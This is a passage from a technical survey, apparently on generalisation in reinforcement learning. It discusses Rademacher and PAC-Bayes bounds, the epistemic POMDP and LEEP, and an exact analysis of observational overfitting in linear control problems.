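A better measure of a set of policies is how differently its members can perform on the same levels. To calculate its Rademacher complexity, flip a fair coin for each training level and mark the level +1 or −1. Then look for the policy that earns as much as possible on the levels marked +1 and as little as possible on the others. Averaged over the coin flips and the draw of levels, its score is

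$$\text{Rad}_m(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i R_{c_i}(\pi)\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies, $\sigma_i$ is the sign of level $i$ and "sup" means the largest value that policies in the set can reach or approach. If the set contains only one policy, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. If it contains a policy for every pattern of signs, scoring 1 on each positive level and 0 on each negative one, the complexity is 1/2, since half the levels are positive on average.

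With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the set satisfies

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J(\pi) \le 2\,\text{Rad}_m(\Pi) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A complexity of 1/2 makes the right-hand side larger than 1, so the bound is again useless. The maze networks of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues were probably close to this case with 1,000 training levels, since they could memorise random rewards in that many levels. They still generalised well when trained with ordinary rewards. The bound covers every policy the network could represent, including those that memorise, so it can't reflect a tendency of training to find policies that generalise.

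### Drawing the randomness in advance

The theory of Rademacher complexity comes from supervised learning and doesn't allow for data that change with the policy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by drawing all the random numbers $\xi_0, \dots, \xi_T$ before the episode starts. Everything that follows is then deterministic:

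$$s_0 = \mathcal{I}(\xi_0), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}\big(s_t, \pi(s_t), \xi_t\big).$$

For sticky actions, $\xi_t$ could be a number between 0 and 1, and the game would repeat the previous action whenever it is below 0.25. A different policy would visit different states, but the random numbers would have the same distribution. The return depends only on the policy and these numbers, much as a classifier's loss depends on the classifier and the photograph, so the Rademacher bound applies. Wang and colleagues call a problem "reparameterizable" if one can write it in this form.

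They then limit the complexity by assuming that small changes have limited effects. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most $L$ times that distance. Let $L_{t1}$ and $L_{t2}$ be the constants of the transition function for changes in the state and the action, and $L_{\pi 1}$ the policy's constant for changes in the state. Two slightly different states can then move apart by a factor of up to

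$$\nu = L_{t1} + L_{t2}L_{\pi 1}$$

at each step, partly because the dynamics separate them and partly because the policy acts differently in them. With $L_{\pi 2}$ the policy's constant for changes in its parameters and $L_r$ the reward's constant for changes in the state, the return's constant for changes in the parameters is at most

$$\beta = L_r L_{t2} L_{\pi 2} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \frac{\nu^t - 1}{\nu - 1}.$$

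For a policy with $k$ parameters and a weight vector of length at most 1, the complexity is then at most of order $\beta\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training episodes.

The sum in $\beta$ depends strongly on $\nu$. Without discounting and with $T = 128$, it is about 1,200 for $\nu = 0.9$, 8,300 for $\nu = 1$ and 22 million for $\nu = 1.1$. A robot whose motion dies down after a nudge therefore has a far better guarantee than one that has to balance. The result doesn't cover tasks with sharp jumps, such as a game where a character that lands one pixel short falls into a pit. It also doesn't cover ordinary decision processes with discrete states, which are reparameterizable but not smooth.

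### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions in a random linear system, training perceptron policies on 128 episodes and testing them on 128 new ones. They varied the policy's smoothness by dividing the outputs of its last layer by a temperature, so a higher temperature makes the policy less sensitive to the state. As predicted, raising the temperature from 0.001 to 1,000 lowered the gap, from 0.554 to 0.471. They describe the opposite trend in their commentary, but the published numbers are clear. The gap fell by only 15%, while an estimate of the policy's sensitivity, based on the size of its weights, fell by a factor of 67.

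The gap also grew with the size of the network, though not steadily:

| Parameters | Gap |
|---|---|
| 65,600 | 0.204 |
| 131,300 | 0.183 |
| 263,200 | 0.214 |
| 583,400 | 0.336 |
| 1.1 million | 0.418 |

From the smallest network to the largest, $\sqrt{k}$ grows about fourfold and the gap about doubles. In several of Song and colleagues' control tasks, however, larger networks generalised better. The two results needn't conflict, because those tasks included level-specific features for the agent to ignore and this task did not. But together they show that a bound that grows with the number of parameters can't explain the gap in general.

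The learning rate also affected the gap, since different rates led to different local optima. The bound can't account for this because it holds for every policy in the set and doesn't depend on how training found a particular one.

The simulations also changed the environment at test time. Wang and colleagues call the resulting error external, to distinguish it from the intrinsic error of a finite sample. In their analysis, a change in the starting state can grow by a factor of $\nu$ at each step, while a change in the transition function adds a new error at every step. Increasing the size of the change in the starting state from 1 to 1,000 had no steady effect on the gap, which ranged from 0.477 to 0.659. The same increase in the size of the change in the transition function raised the gap from 11 to 73,300.

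### Weights that tolerate noise

A different bound, from what statisticians call the PAC-Bayes approach, replaces the single trained policy with a random one. Choose a distribution $P$ over the parameters before training, and after training choose another distribution $Q$, for example the trained weights plus random noise. For returns between 0 and 1, the version in Wang and colleagues' analysis limits the average gap of policies drawn from $Q$ to

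$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

This formula depends on how far training moved the weights compared with how much noise the policy can tolerate, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in it. If $P$ and $Q$ are both normal distributions with standard deviation $s$ in every direction, and their centres are a distance $r$ apart, the KL divergence is $r^2/2s^2$. With 16,000 samples and $r = 10$, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.18 for $s = 1$ but 1.58 for $s = 0.1$.

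This gives some theoretical support to the idea that flat solutions generalise, since a flat solution keeps its return when noise perturbs the weights. But the number of parameters still matters indirectly. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 600,000 weights moves the network a distance of about 775, whereas training moved it 10. Few networks would still play well after that, and if the noisy policies play badly, a small gap only means that they play about as badly in new environments as in the training ones.

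### Policies that ignore the scenery

Song and colleagues apply the Rademacher bound to observational overfitting by treating each level as one sample. In their construction, where levels differ only in the level-specific features $g_\theta$, a policy that ignores those features earns the same return $R(\pi)$ in every level, so

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i R_{\theta_i}(\pi) = R(\pi)\,\bar{\sigma},$$

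with $\bar\sigma$ the average of the signs. If every policy in the set ignores $g_\theta$ and earns the same return, the average of $R(\pi)\,\bar\sigma$ over the coin flips is zero, so the complexity is zero. No such policy can do well on the positive levels and badly on the negative ones, because it can't tell them apart.

The condition that all the policies earn the same return matters because, if some play better than others, one can pick a good policy when most signs are positive and a bad one when most are negative. With returns from 0 to 1 and 200 levels, this gives a complexity of about 0.028, even though the actual gap of each policy is exactly zero. The complexity shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

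The complexity is harder to interpret in an ordinary game, because returns also vary with the difficulty of the level. An agent that ignores the clouds in CoinRun will still do better on easy levels than on hard ones. Even in the simpler construction, a network that receives both parts of the observation can represent policies that use $g_\theta$, so the set includes those policies too. The zero complexity therefore describes the benefit of ignoring the scenery, but doesn't show that training will produce an agent that ignores it.

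### Scenery that was never in training

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, extend the reparameterised analysis to an agent that trains with a clean picture and then meets a distractor, such as a new background. An encoder $\phi$ turns each picture $s$ into a list of features, and the policy acts on those features. At test time the agent sees $f(s)$ instead of $s$. If the distractor never moves the features by more than $\varrho$, it adds at most

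$$L_{r2}\,L_{\pi 1}\,\varrho\;\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

to the gap. Here $L_{r2}$ is the reward's Lipschitz constant for changes in the action, and $L_{\pi 1}$ is the policy's constant for changes in the features. Suppose $L_{r2}L_{\pi 1}\varrho = 0.01$, so that the distractor can change the reward by at most 0.01 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode of 1,000 steps, the discounted loss is then at most about 1.

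The full bound also has terms for a finite sample, altered starting states and altered dynamics. More training episodes shrink only the finite-sample terms, so further training on the clean picture doesn't reduce the distractor's contribution unless it happens to bring the features of $s$ and $f(s)$ closer together. Lyu and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on reducing $\varrho$, the only one of these quantities they regard as controllable. Reducing $\varrho$ isn't enough on its own, because an encoder that gives every picture the same features achieves $\varrho = 0$ but leaves the agent unable to tell pictures apart.

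Another weakness of the proof is that it compares the rewards of the two sets of actions on the same sequence of states. In a real test, a wrong action changes the next state, and the resulting difference can grow by a factor of up to $\nu$ per step. The formula above has no term for this growth, so it can understate the loss when an agent plays a whole episode with the distractor present.

The experiments share this restriction. Lyu and colleagues trained agents with six methods, then replaced the backgrounds or colours in recorded episodes and measured how much the features and actions changed. They report that the results agree with the theory. They also checked the policy's smoothness by sampling 10,000 pairs of states and finding the steepest change in action between any pair. However, the steepest change in a finite sample of distinct points is always finite, so the check was almost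 certain to pass even if the policy was not smooth.

### Similar environments that are hard to search

All these bounds depend on what counts as a sample. An agent that plays each of 200 levels 500 times has 100,000 episodes but only 200 independent draws of a level. The inequality for a fixed policy gives 0.004 with 100,000 samples, but the correct figure for new levels is still 0.087, which uses 200. Wang and colleagues count episodes, so their bound applies to new levels only if each training episode takes place on a fresh level. They therefore class the CoinRun gap as mostly external error, while Song and colleagues count levels and class such a gap as intrinsic.

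Having enough levels doesn't guarantee that an agent can find a good policy with a reasonable number of interactions. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, isolate this problem by letting the agent draw as many environments as it likes. The agent can also jump to any state in an environment and try any action there. They call each such trial a query and count only the number of queries.

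A classical result, the simulation lemma, suggests that the search is easy when the environments are very similar. If the rewards in two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$ and their transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$, any policy's returns differ by at most $H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$, where $H$ is the number of decisions in an episode and the total reward is at most 1. With 100 decisions, identical transitions and reward differences of at most 0.0001, the returns differ by at most 0.01, so a policy that works in one environment also works in the other.

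This guarantee no longer holds when the differences per step are around $1/H$. Malik and colleagues prove that the search can then take exponentially many queries, even under a condition they call Weak Proximity, which requires that some single policy be near-optimal from the starting state in every environment.

Their example is a tree of left-or-right decisions. One leaf, the same in every environment, gives the full reward of 1. By halfway down, the tree has split into about $2^{H/2}$ branches, and every branch that doesn't contain the common leaf has a decoy leaf that also gives a reward of 1. The decoy is at the same position in each of these branches, but that position changes between environments. Small rewards in the lower part of the tree guide the agent to the leaves with reward 1, so any single environment is easy to solve.

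An agent that solves one environment will almost certainly have found a decoy. Over the distribution of environments, an agent that follows the path to a decoy earns at most $2/H$ on average, while one that follows the path to the common leaf earns 1. To find the common leaf, the agent has to search the branches, and with 100 decisions there are about 563 trillion branches.

Malik and colleagues give the number of queries needed as the smaller of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ and $2^d$, up to a constant factor, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features describing each state and action. For this tree, $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ seems too high. After finding one decoy, an agent can check the same position in the other branches, usually with one query each, to find the branch where that position gives no reward. This takes roughly $2^{H/2}$ queries, which is still exponential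 in $H$, instead of $2^H$.

Similar constructions show that the problem remains when the transitions vary instead of the rewards, and when the agent can practise briefly in the test environment. Learning a better representation doesn't avoid the problem either, because if an encoding of the states would make the search easy, finding that encoding must be hard in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that good policies in CoinRun are hidden in this way. But the tree example shows that similar rewards, a shared solution and easy individual levels don't guarantee an efficient search.

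### What makes the search tractable

Malik and colleagues restore tractability with Strong Proximity, under which the shared policy has to be near-optimal from every state, not just from the start. The tree violates this condition, because the best path inside a decoy's branch depends on the environment. Without such traps, an agent can build a policy one decision at a time. At each step it draws $n$ environments, estimates the value of each action in all of them and keeps the action with the highest average. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy with probability $1-\delta$, apart from errors in the value estimates and in the shared policy, it needs

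$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2H|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right).$$

This number grows only polynomially with the length of the episode, but it can still be large. For 100 decisions, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 9 million environments per decision, or 900 million in total.

The theorem also requires deterministic transitions that are the same in every environment, so only the rewards may vary. Under those conditions, the algorithm outputs just a list of actions, one for each time step. Such a list would fail in CoinRun if a pit appeared in a different place. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is far from practice and present the condition as a first step.

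The table sorts the results by what they count.

| Result | What it limits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, finite set or Rademacher bound, with levels as samples | Gap on new levels | Environments |
| Reparameterised bound for smooth tasks | Gap in new episodes | Episodes with independent random numbers |
| Distractor term | Loss from a changed picture | Neither |
| Hidden path in a tree | Cost of finding a policy that generalises | Interactions, with environments free |
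| Strong Proximity | Cost of finding a policy that generalises | Both |

### Not knowing which environment it is

A limited number of environments causes a further problem that ordinary classification does not have. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a finite training set makes a fully observed task partially observable. Suppose a door opens to either action A or action B, depending on the symbol on it. The symbol contains all the information the agent needs, but if the symbol is new, the agent may have learned only enough from the training levels to be 60% sure that the answer is A.

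The agent can try repeatedly, and the answer stays the same. The table compares four ways of choosing. The last column gives the average number of wrong tries before the door opens, with unlimited tries.

| Rule | Opens within 1 try | Within 2 | Within 10 | Average wrong tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% | 60% | No finite average |
| Fair coin each time | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
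| A with probability 0.55 each time | 51% | 76% | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| A first, then B | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |

With one try, this is ordinary classification, and the most likely answer is the best choice. With ten tries, always choosing A fails on 40% of such doors, while choosing by a fair coin flip each time fails on about one in a thousand. An agent with memory does best, because it can rule out A after one failure. An agent without memory minimises the average number of wrong tries by choosing each action with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which gives the 0.55 in the table.

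Standard training gives the agent no reason to learn any of this. It can learn the answer for every training door, so a policy that never needs a second try is optimal. This may partly explain why Keshari found that some Procgen agents did worse when they always took their most probable action, though repeated actions can also have other causes.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise the argument by treating the agent's uncertainty as part of the task. Many decision processes may be consistent with the training data, some more probable than others. In the task they define, each episode uses one of these processes, drawn at random according to its probability and not revealed to the agent. They call this task an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means related to knowledge and "POMDP" stands for "partially observed Markov decision process". If the probabilities correctly describe the uncertainty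 that remains after seeing the training data, a policy's expected return in this task equals its expected return at test time.

This claim concerns environments. More practice on the same doors can't settle what a new symbol means, but more doors might.

When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, the policy with the best average reward can be suboptimal in most environments, or even in all of them. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 199 in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of environments, but it averages −1 per step, worse than the −0.5 from choosing between the two at random. In another example, there are two equally likely environments and two risky actions. The first action earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other, and the second does the reverse. Each averages −0.5, so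 the agent should do nothing, even though that isn't the best choice in either environment.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the basic idea with pictures of clothing from ten categories. The agent had to name the category, lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right or had made 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN agent repeated its first wrong answer on every later try. Guessing at random after the first mistake, or working through the categories from most to least likely, worked better on new pictures. All three methods did equally well on the training pictures.

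The agent should be decisive where its training levels determine the best action and try alternatives where they don't, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is only a partial solution. LEEP, Ghosh and colleagues' method, approximates this behaviour by training four PPO policies on different random samples of the training levels. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combined one. If all four agree, the combined policy is as decisive as they are. If one gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other three give 0.2 and 0.8, the combined policy chooses A with probability 0.9/1.7, or about 53%.

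With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in maze, heist and dodgeball and matched it in bigfish. With only 50 levels of maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP's did not. In maze, LEEP also beat an ensemble without the penalty and a version that averaged the four policies instead of taking the highest probabilities. The ensemble without the penalty still beat PPO, so part of the benefit comes from using several policies. Ghosh and colleagues chose the four games because earlier work had found large gaps in them, so the results don't show how LEEP would do across all sixteen games.

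## A linear control problem solved exactly

Song and colleagues calculated the expected generalisation gap exactly, rather than just bounding it, for one small control problem. The policy is a single matrix, so one can follow its weights from random starting values to the end of training.

### One action and two encodings

The state $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The agent takes one action, which is added to the state, and its task is to bring the result to zero. As in the projected control tasks, the observation contains the state in two encodings, one fixed and one new in each level:

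$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c\, s \\ W_\theta\, s \end{bmatrix}, \qquad a = K o, \qquad \text{cost} = \tfrac12 \lVert s + a \rVert^2 .$$

The first encoding has $n$ numbers and the second has $p$, usually many more. Both matrices preserve lengths, so either encoding alone contains the whole state. The policy $K$ has $n$ rows of $n+p$ weights. Write $K_c$ for the part that multiplies the invariant features and $K_g$ for the part that multiplies the level-specific ones. Averaged over states, the cost in level $\theta$ is

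$$C_\theta(K) = \tfrac12 \lVert I + K_c W_c + K_g W_\theta \rVert^2,$$

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. With $n = p = 1$, this is the earlier example of the character jumping a pit, apart from the constants.

A policy is perfect on a single training level if $K_c W_c + K_g W_\theta = -I$. For $n = 10$ and $p = 1{,}000$, that is 100 equations for 10,100 weights, so infinitely many policies have zero cost. One family of them is

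$$K_c = -\alpha W_c^\top, \qquad K_g = -(1-\alpha) W_\theta^\top .$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the policy reads only the invariant features, and at $\alpha = 0$ it reads only the level-specific ones.

Over all levels, only one policy is perfect. A random encoding is as likely to be $W_\theta$ as $-W_\theta$, so the cross terms cancel on average and the expected cost on new levels is

$$C(K) = \tfrac12 \lVert I + K_c W_c \rVert^2 + \frac{n}{2p} \lVert K_g \rVert^2 .$$

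The first term is zero only if $K_c = -W_c^\top$, and the second only if the policy ignores the level-specific features. For the family above, the expected cost is $(1-\alpha)^2\, n(1+n/p)/2$. With $n = 10$ and $p = 1{,}000$, this is 0 at $\alpha = 1$, 1.26 at $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and 5.05 at $\alpha = 0$. An agent that does nothing has an expected cost of 5, so a policy that uses only the level-specific features of its training level does slightly worse on a new level than doing nothing.

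### The curvature of the training cost

Suppose there are $m$ training levels with encodings $W_1, \dots, W_m$. The calculation assumes that the encodings don't overlap, meaning that $W_i^\top W_j = 0$ for any two different levels, which requires $mn \le p$. Song and colleagues get such encodings by cutting a random orthogonal matrix into blocks. Encodings drawn independently would overlap a little, and a typical entry of $W_i^\top W_j$ would be about 0.03 in size for $p = 1{,}000$.

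Every row of $K$ has the same Hessian. If $O_i$ is the matrix that stacks $W_c$ on $W_i$, the Hessian is the average of $O_i O_i^\top$ over the training levels. It has only three different curvatures:

| Effect of moving a row's weights in this direction | Curvature | Number of directions | With $n = 10$, $p = 1{,}000$, $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the action in the same way in every training level | $(m+1)/m$ | $n$ | 10 with curvature 1.1 |
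| Changes it differently between levels, averaging to zero | $1/m$ | $n(m-1)$ | 90 with curvature 0.1 |
| Changes it in none of the training levels | 0 | $n + p - nm$ | 910 flat |

Adding levels removes flat directions, but some remain as long as $mn \le p$. With 100 levels, 10 remain in each row. They exist because a policy can sum a separate decoder for each training level, $K_g = -(W_1^\top + \dots + W_m^\top)$, and ignore the invariant features. The encodings don't overlap, so only the matching decoder contributes to the output on each training level, which makes the policy perfect on those levels.

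### What gradient descent leaves behind

The gradient of level $i$'s cost is $(I + K O_i)\,O_i^\top$. Each of its rows is a combination of observations that the agent could receive in that level. Flat directions are at right angles to all such observations, so a gradient step never moves the weights along them. Whatever component the random starting matrix $K_0$ has in those directions is still there when training ends:

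$$K_\infty = K_{\min} + K_0\,(I - \Pi).$$

Here $\Pi$ projects a row onto the span of the training observations, and $K_{\min}$ is the perfect policy with the smallest weights. Estimating the gradient from sampled states wouldn't change this, because each sample's update is also along a training observation.

With several training levels, the smallest-weight policy already relies mostly on the invariant features. It has $\alpha = m/(m+1)$ and a decoder for each training level with weight $1/(m+1)$. One set of weights on the invariant features works for every level, whereas reading the level-specific features requires a new set for each, so using the invariant features takes less weight overall. With one level the policy relies equally on both encodings, and with ten levels $10/11$ of its output comes from the invariant one.

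Song and colleagues' Theorem 1 combines these two parts. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\psi$, the expected cost on new levels after training simplifies to

$$\frac{n\,(1 + nm/p)}{2(m+1)^2} \;+\; \frac{\psi^2 n^2}{2}\left[\frac{m+2}{m+1} - \frac{m^2 n}{(m+1)\,p}\right].$$

The first term is the cost of $K_{\min}$, and the second comes from the part of the starting weights that remains after training. Training cost is zero in every case, so the sum of the two terms is also the generalisation gap, measured in costs instead of returns. The table gives both terms for $n = 10$ and $p = 1{,}000$.

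| Training levels | Flat directions per row | Cost of $K_{\min}$ | Cost from starting weights, $\psi = 1$ | Cost from starting weights, $\psi = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 74.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 910 | 0.045 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 510 | 0.003 | 26.5 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With $\psi = 1$, an untrained policy has an expected cost of 105. Training on ten levels halves this, but the cost is still ten times that of doing nothing. Almost all of this cost comes from weights that training never changed. With $\psi = 0.1$, training on the same ten levels produces a policy with a cost of about 0.55, a ninth of the cost of doing nothing. The algorithm and the set of perfect policies are also the same in both cases.

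A fixed $\psi$ of 1 is a harsh choice because common initialisation schemes use smaller weights when a layer has more inputs. With $\psi = 1/\sqrt{n+p}$, or about 0.03, the second term at ten levels would be about 0.05, roughly equal to the first.

The cost from the starting weights falls slowly at first and then almost vanishes as the levels come to cover the $p$ dimensions. Song and colleagues point out that this happens because the Hessian's rank rises, not because of the averaging used to derive bounds proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the levels were drawn independently instead of being non-overlapping, 101 of them would generally give 1,010 independent equations for the 1,010 weights in each row. Only the policy that ignores the level-specific features would then be perfect, and the gap would be exactly zero.

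### Equally flat minima that generalise differently

The calculation also implies that no measure of sharpness based on the Hessian of the training cost can rank policies that are perfect on the same training levels, although Song and colleagues don't draw this inference. The training cost is quadratic, so its Hessian is the same everywhere, and all these policies have the same curvature in every direction. Yet with ten training levels, the cost on new levels is 0 for the policy that ignores the level-specific features, 0.045 for $K_{\min}$, and about 50 for the typical result of training from $\psi = 1$. The starting weights determine which perfect policy gradient descent reaches.

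Sharpness also doesn't reliably predict generalisation across training sets of different sizes, because the result depends on the measure of sharpness. As the number of training levels rises from 1 to 100, generalisation improves and the largest curvature falls from 2 to 1.01, so by this measure the landscape gets flatter. But the number of flat directions per row falls from 1,000 to 10, which suggests that it gets sharper. The sum of the curvatures in a row stays at 20.

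Initialisation matters this much only because nothing else changes the weights along the flat directions. A small L2 penalty would gradually shrink the surviving weights to zero and bring the policy close to $K_{\min}$. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, can also move the weights along directions in which the gradient has no component.

### Episodes that never end

In the full version of the problem, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the agent acts repeatedly. The state follows $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$, and the cost is the sum of $s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t$ over an infinite episode, so large actions are penalised too. Song and colleagues used states of 10 numbers and a matrix $A$ that rotates the state and shrinks it by 1% per step. $B$, $Q$ and $R$ were identity matrices. The program calculated the cost and its gradient exactly, so sampling noise did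 not affect the results.

This cost isn't convex, because the same policy acts at every step and its effects multiply. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) proves that when the agent sees the state directly, gradient descent with small enough steps still converges to the best policy from any initial policy that keeps the system stable.

With several training levels and encoded observations, the gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of level-specific dimensions $p$. In Song and colleagues' workshop version, a line of slope ½ fits the results on log-log axes. The one-step formula doesn't predict this. Square-root growth would multiply the gap by ten between $p = 100$ and $p = 10{,}000$. For ten levels, $n = 10$ and $\psi = 1$, the formula's second term is 9.1 at $p = 100$, 50 at $p = 1{,}000$ and 54.1 at $p = 10{,}000$, and it can never exceed 54.6.

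Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, reran the infinite-horizon problem with states of 20 numbers, using code from the original experiments. The table shows average costs on new levels over ten runs. A policy with direct access to the state has a cost of 32.1.

| Training levels | Level-specific dimensions | One layer | Two linear layers | Invariant policy optimisation |
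|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 70.3 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 94.7 | 79.1 | 59.4 |

The 32.1 figure matches a system whose state shrinks by 1% per step, where an agent that does nothing would have a cost of about 1,005. So these policies learned a lot that carried over to new levels, unlike the one-step policies trained from $\psi = 1$.

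As the number of level-specific dimensions increases from 100 to 2,000, the one-layer policy's cost above 32.1 rises from 14.2 to 62.6. This 4.4-fold rise is very close to the square root of the 20-fold increase in dimensions, $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. The one-step formula fits only the first part of the rise. For starting weights of a fixed size, its second term triples between 100 and 500 dimensions, because five levels cover most of the smaller space but little of the larger one. Between 500 and 2,000 dimensions, that term rises by another 12.5%, while the measured excess rises by 64%.

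Song and colleagues suggest that the difference arises from non-convexity, because gradient descent tends to reach worse optima. There is reason to doubt this for a one-layer policy. The cost of level $i$ still depends on $K$ only through $K O_i$, so each gradient step is still a combination of training observations and leaves the flat components unchanged. If the encodings of the training levels are linearly independent, the gradient also vanishes only at policies that are optimal on every training level. So if plain gradient descent converges, it ends at whichever of these policies is nearest to its starting point, as in the one-step problem.

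Non-convexity can still increase the cost of a given error. For example, if the state is a single number that shrinks by 1% per step when no action is taken, the best action is about $-0.61$ times the state, and the cost from a starting state of 1 is 1.6. Moving the multiplier 0.3 closer to zero raises the cost to 2.0, and moving it 0.6 closer raises the cost to 25. In the one-step problem, doubling an error only quadruples the cost it adds.

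This magnifies errors but doesn't explain why they should grow with $p$. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the starting matrix had the same overall size at every $p$, so by the one-step reasoning its effect on new levels should shrink as $p$ grows. The growth could come from training that stopped before converging, or from an optimiser that moves weights along the flat directions. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent and checking whether the flat components change would help to settle this.

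### Adding layers without adding functions

Replacing $K$ with a product of matrices, such as $K_1 K_2$, changes how the policy learns but not what it can represent, as long as the middle layer is wide enough. Song and colleagues added several 100 × 100 linear layers and, separately, widened a two-layer policy. Both changes shrank the gap and made the overall matrix smaller, as measured by three different norms. Sonar and colleagues' two-layer policy, with 200 units in the middle, also beat the one-layer policy in every row of the table.

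The one-step analysis suggests why extra layers could matter. If $K_2$ is applied to the observation first, its components along flat directions still never change. But $K_1$ multiplies those components before they affect the action, and $K_1$ does change during training. The policy's response to unfamiliar features is therefore no longer fixed, and may shrink or grow.

*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives a more complete explanation of the effect of width. It analyses networks with one hidden linear layer and a squared loss, and the one-step cost is also a squared loss. If the hidden layer is wide and the random starting weights have a suitable scale, training ends close to the smallest-weight solution. In the ten-level example, that would remove nearly all of the second term and leave a cost of about 0.045. The theorem doesn't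 cover the infinite-horizon cost.

Some of the benefit that Song and colleagues attribute to overparametrisation through depth may come from starting with a smaller policy. They initialised every layer as an orthogonal matrix multiplied by 0.5, so each added square layer halves the size of the starting policy. In the one-step formula, halving $\psi$ cuts the cost from the starting weights to a quarter. A fair comparison would rescale the layers so that every policy starts at the same size. Widening a two-layer policy doesn't shrink the starting policy, so the results for width are better evidence that overparametrisation helps.

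Adding layers didn't push the policy towards a low-rank matrix, although it does in matrix completion (filling in a table's missing entries). Standard norm-based predictors from supervised learning also mostly failed to track the generalisation gap as layers were added.

The last column of Sonar and colleagues' table gives results for a method designed to find policies that work for the same reason in every level. Each training level has its own policy matrix, and the agent acts on their average. Training updates the matrices in turn, adjusting each one to lower the average policy's cost in that matrix's level. The aim is a point where changing any one matrix alone can't lower the cost in its level. The method did best in most of the comparisons, but the plain two-layer policy did better with 100 level-specific dimensions.

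The method is designed to find a policy that is optimal in all training levels at once. This principle can't explain its success here, because with so few levels, many policies that use the level-specific features also meet that condition. The gain must come from how the method trains. Averaging may help by shrinking the random starting weights. If five matrices start from independent random weights, their average has weights $1/\sqrt5$ as large. In the one-step formula, this would reduce the part of the cost due to the starting weights to a fifth.

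*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also used the problem to test whether agents ignore distractors, with a two-layer linear policy whose first layer is the learned representation.

### When smaller weights generalise worse

In the one-step formula, shrinking the random starting weights always lowers the expected cost on new levels, towards the small cost of the smallest-weight policy. In other linear control problems, the smallest-weight policy can generalise badly. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a related problem in which the agent sees the state directly but trains from only a few starting states. Their version puts no cost on actions and starts training from $K = 0$. Many policies again minimise the training cost, since it doesn't determine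 what to do from other starting states.

What the agent learns about those states depends on where the system takes it. If the uncontrolled system leaves the state where it is, the agent only ever sees multiples and combinations of its training states. Razin and colleagues prove that its policy then does nothing in any other direction. At the opposite extreme, they consider a system with $D$ dimensions that moves the state from the first dimension to the second, then to the third, and so on in a cycle. An agent that trains only from the first dimension passes through all the others early in training, before it has learned to stop the motion. After training for episodes of $H$ steps, the error it makes from unseen starts is at most

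$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

of the error made by a policy that is perfect in training and does nothing in the unseen directions. With $D = 5$, this is 64% for 5 steps and 2.6% for 45.

Of the perfect policies, the one that does nothing in unseen directions has the smallest weights. Gradient descent starting from zero finds a solution with larger weights here, and that solution generalises better. So gradient descent doesn't always find the smallest-weight solution in control problems, even when it starts from zero. For $D = H = 5$, the squared norm of the learned matrix is 2.2, while the minimum is 1.

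This remedy doesn't work in Song and colleagues' problem, because a longer episode visits more states but never exposes the policy to another level's encoding. Experience within the training levels can make up for a lack of starting states, but when the observation causes the overfitting, only new levels can reduce the number of flat directions.

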